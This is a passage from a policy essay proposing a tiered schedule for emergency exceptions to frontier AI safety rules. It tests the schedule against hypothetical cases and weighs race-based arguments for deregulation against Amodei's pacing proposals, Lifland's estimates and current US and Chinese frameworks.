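5. Duration: after 30 days, 13 hospitals are working normally. The regulator checks that the attackers are still inside the last one and renews access for that hospital only.
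6. Review: the logs show that one team member scanned a supplier's network without permission. That person loses access. The hospitals' claim was true, so they face no penalty.

The request fits because the attack is a specific event that outsiders can confirm, and everyone will be able to tell when it ends.

A bigger request would fall under a higher tier. If the team wanted an unreleased model with five weeks of testing left, the government would have to declare an emergency and the regulator would spend a few days running its own tests. The team could use the tier 1 model in the meantime. If the team asked the developer to switch off monitoring because it slowed the work down, the developer would have to refuse, since monitoring is part of the floor.

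American policy already includes a simple version of this access. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The order sets no trigger or time limit for that help.

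### A rival said to be months ahead

Suppose a defence ministry believes a rival state's best model is four months ahead. It asks the regulator to let a domestic developer release a new model without a ten-week test for dangerous abilities.

1. Trigger: there has been no attack or other incident, and nobody outside the ministry can confirm the gap. Even a disappointing new model from the rival would not disprove the claim, because a better one might be secret.
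2. Postponed proof: the regulator asks when the developer would complete the test. The ministry replies that it can wait until the country is ahead. But the rival could catch up again, so this is not an end date.
3. Waiver: the ministry would have to show that this particular test is causing serious harm. Its argument is about speed in general and would apply equally to every other test.
4. Alternatives: if the ministry wants to strengthen its defences, its own staff can study the model under restrictions. A public release would also let the rival's engineers use it.
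5. Floor: if the test covers weapons that could cause mass deaths, nobody may waive it.

The regulator would have to refuse, even if the ministry were right about the gap. It could offer more testers to finish testing sooner, and consider a new request if a specific threat appeared. A developer that made the same request would have a weaker case, since it would profit from an early release.

Someone could also truthfully make this kind of claim at almost any time. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. With gaps that small, a rival is nearly always close behind or has just moved ahead.

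Skipping the test might also gain little time. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Research would also continue during a ten-week release test. The comparison is loose, and Lifland considers the estimate slightly low, but the ministry should have to explain why its request would gain much more time.

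### The case for relaxing safeguards in a race

Supporters of relaxing safeguards can make a better case than the ministry did. A country's safety rules don't bind its rivals, so the rules slow down only the more careful side. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. An authoritarian government with such a lead could decide how safe everyone's AI would be. On these assumptions, a month's delay for a safety test may be more dangerous than the accidents the test would prevent.

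This argument exposes a weakness in the schedule, whose triggers mostly depend on harm that has started or is about to start. A country that waited for visible proof that it was losing a race might get it too late.

The assumption that a lead could grow has some support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, rejects a pause. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

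In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea of giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts national security as the standard and argues that dropping the rules would achieve it only if three assumptions held.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Those figures are now old, but Amodei's more recent estimate also suggests a fairly short lead. Abiri's reply faces a harder problem if AI speeds up its own development, because past catching-up may then be a poor guide to how long a lead will last.

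The second assumption is that rules slow innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. This is his weakest reply, because much of the research he relies on is about pollution, not software. But he may not need it if a safety test delays progress by only days.

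The third is that moving faster makes a country safer. Abiri expects the opposite, with more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. This is his best answer to the ministry. An untested model with a dangerous flaw threatens the country that releases it, and a rival that copies the model gains the same abilities.

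He also points out that the argument from competition suits technology companies that dislike oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false.

Abiri argues against giving up safety oversight in general. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want to shorten one test for one system. Tier 3 allows that only if the applicant can show what harm the test is causing.

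### Ways around the schedule

A government could not relax safeguards under tier 2 just by declaring the race an emergency. The regulator would also have to find that serious harm was likely before testing could finish, and the permission could last at most 180 days, including its single renewal. No schedule can stop a government with a reliable majority from changing the law. The government would have to do so in public, though, whereas an American president can renew an old emergency declaration with a sentence.

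Time limits also don't help once a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them. Under the schedule, a developer may therefore never publish a model's weights before testing is complete. Stolen weights and dangerous instructions that a tier 1 user has already received pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The regulator should count these as permanent harms when it sets the criteria for access.

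Secret evidence is more difficult. A ministry may have good intelligence about a rival but be unable to publish it. A panel with security clearance could read the intelligence and hear a cleared lawyer argue the other side, but it would still depend on the ministry to disclose evidence against its own case. Tiers 2 and 3 therefore need at least one fact that the public can check, such as a declared emergency with visible effects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar but more general demand for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

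The people best able to judge an advanced model often work for its developer. One remedy is to put outside evaluators inside the company with roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants a law that requires every leading developer to accept such evaluators. These evaluators would add expertise, but if the company can send them away, they aren't independent enough to decide on a waiver. The regulator also needs its own staff and budget, or it will receive more requests than it can review, as the FDA did in 2020. Some checks, such as whether a permission has expired, need no technical knowledge.

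Slow decisions can cause deaths, as the FDA's insistence on a single faulty coronavirus test did. Officials who can't get permission in time may also use another power with fewer conditions, as some governments did in the pandemic. Checking users in advance prevents much of this at tier 1. Tier 2 could have an urgent route like the one in Article 5, under which the user may start at once, must apply within 24 hours and must stop if the regulator refuses. Tier 3 has no urgent route because it removes a protection entirely. The panel may therefore be too slow someday, and an official may then break the rule openly and answer for it afterwards, as Gross recommends.

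Finally, any written exception gives people something to apply for. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes this kind of objection to a bill in Congress, arguing that the bill is a means of broad deregulation in the name of innovation. Bjørnskov and Voigt's research with Khesali also found more unlawful emergencies in countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

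But leaving exceptions out of the law doesn't remove the pressure to relax safeguards. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI without using Article 46, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten or set out to rewrite their own safety policies. A written exception at least creates a record of who asked to relax a safeguard and why. The objection is still a good reason to keep the list of triggers short, and to write an exception only where someone can describe a plausible emergency that would need it.

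### The exceptions in current proposals

Executive Order 14409 needs no waiver clause because the arrangement it sets up is voluntary. Developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. A developer in a hurry can therefore shorten the review or decline to take part.

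The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this as a possible gap in coverage, along with narrow criteria for which models qualify and reviews too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so the resources for testing are unclear.

The testing framework is secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and listed unanswered questions about which models it covered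 and who could see it.

If Conner is right, the arrangement is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. It may also contain an exception for urgent releases, but outsiders cannot learn what would trigger it or how often anyone has used it. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

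In September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. The legislation he outlined on 30 November would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and set capability thresholds that a developer could cross only with matching gains in safety.

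The limit on self-improvement would stop a developer from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, but Amodei doesn't propose a power to shorten it. The government could also block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. So the discretion in these two rules favours more protection, which is easier to undo than a premature release. Lifland supports the blocking power but expects disputed judgements, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

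States could also go further than the federal law in most areas. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on this point. Letting states do this would stop a weak or heavily waived federal requirement from becoming the national maximum.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for the law. The Straits Times takes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. Amodei has said the wait may get longer. According to Parekh, Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could end the wait without an exception.

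Parekh explains that the 14-day rule has an exemption that lets Anthropic use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. This makes sense because defenders need good tools too, but the boundary is hard to enforce. Training a model to find flaws in software can improve both its security work and its general programming ability, and Anthropic decides which purpose a project serves. The GDPR's research exemption has the same weakness when a company classifies its own product development as research.

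Lifland estimates that applying a 60- to 90-day wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead over China, the longer wait would use up a substantial part of that lead but probably not all of it.

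Lifland wants to go further and pause AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Even this stricter plan contains an exception for competition, and somebody would have to judge whether the talks had failed. An independent panel could at least examine that claim, because negotiations leave a record.

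In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is about how to slow AI down, so someone would still need to write the terms on which anyone could depart from a slowdown.

China has done more planning for AI emergencies, but mainly for those that AI itself causes. Zhang and colleagues describe a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a technical committee issued guidance for generative AI providers. The guidance sorts incidents into four levels of severity and covers the preparation, monitoring, response and recovery phases. Under the guidance, providers should also assess their own response afterwards.

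Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed a voluntary framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets closer oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. This framework strengthens safeguards as the danger increases, whereas the tiers in the illustrative schedule relax them as the need grows. The two could work together, because if experts agreed on severity levels in advance, it would be harder to exaggerate an emergency to reach a higher tier.

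The claim that safeguards slow only one side of the race must also account for China's rules, which require many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues caution that these rules deal mostly with content and ordinary security, and they recommend compulsory tests for catastrophic risks. A ministry that cites Chinese competition could therefore fairly say that China's testing for catastrophic risks is weaker, but not that Chinese developers face no rules before release.
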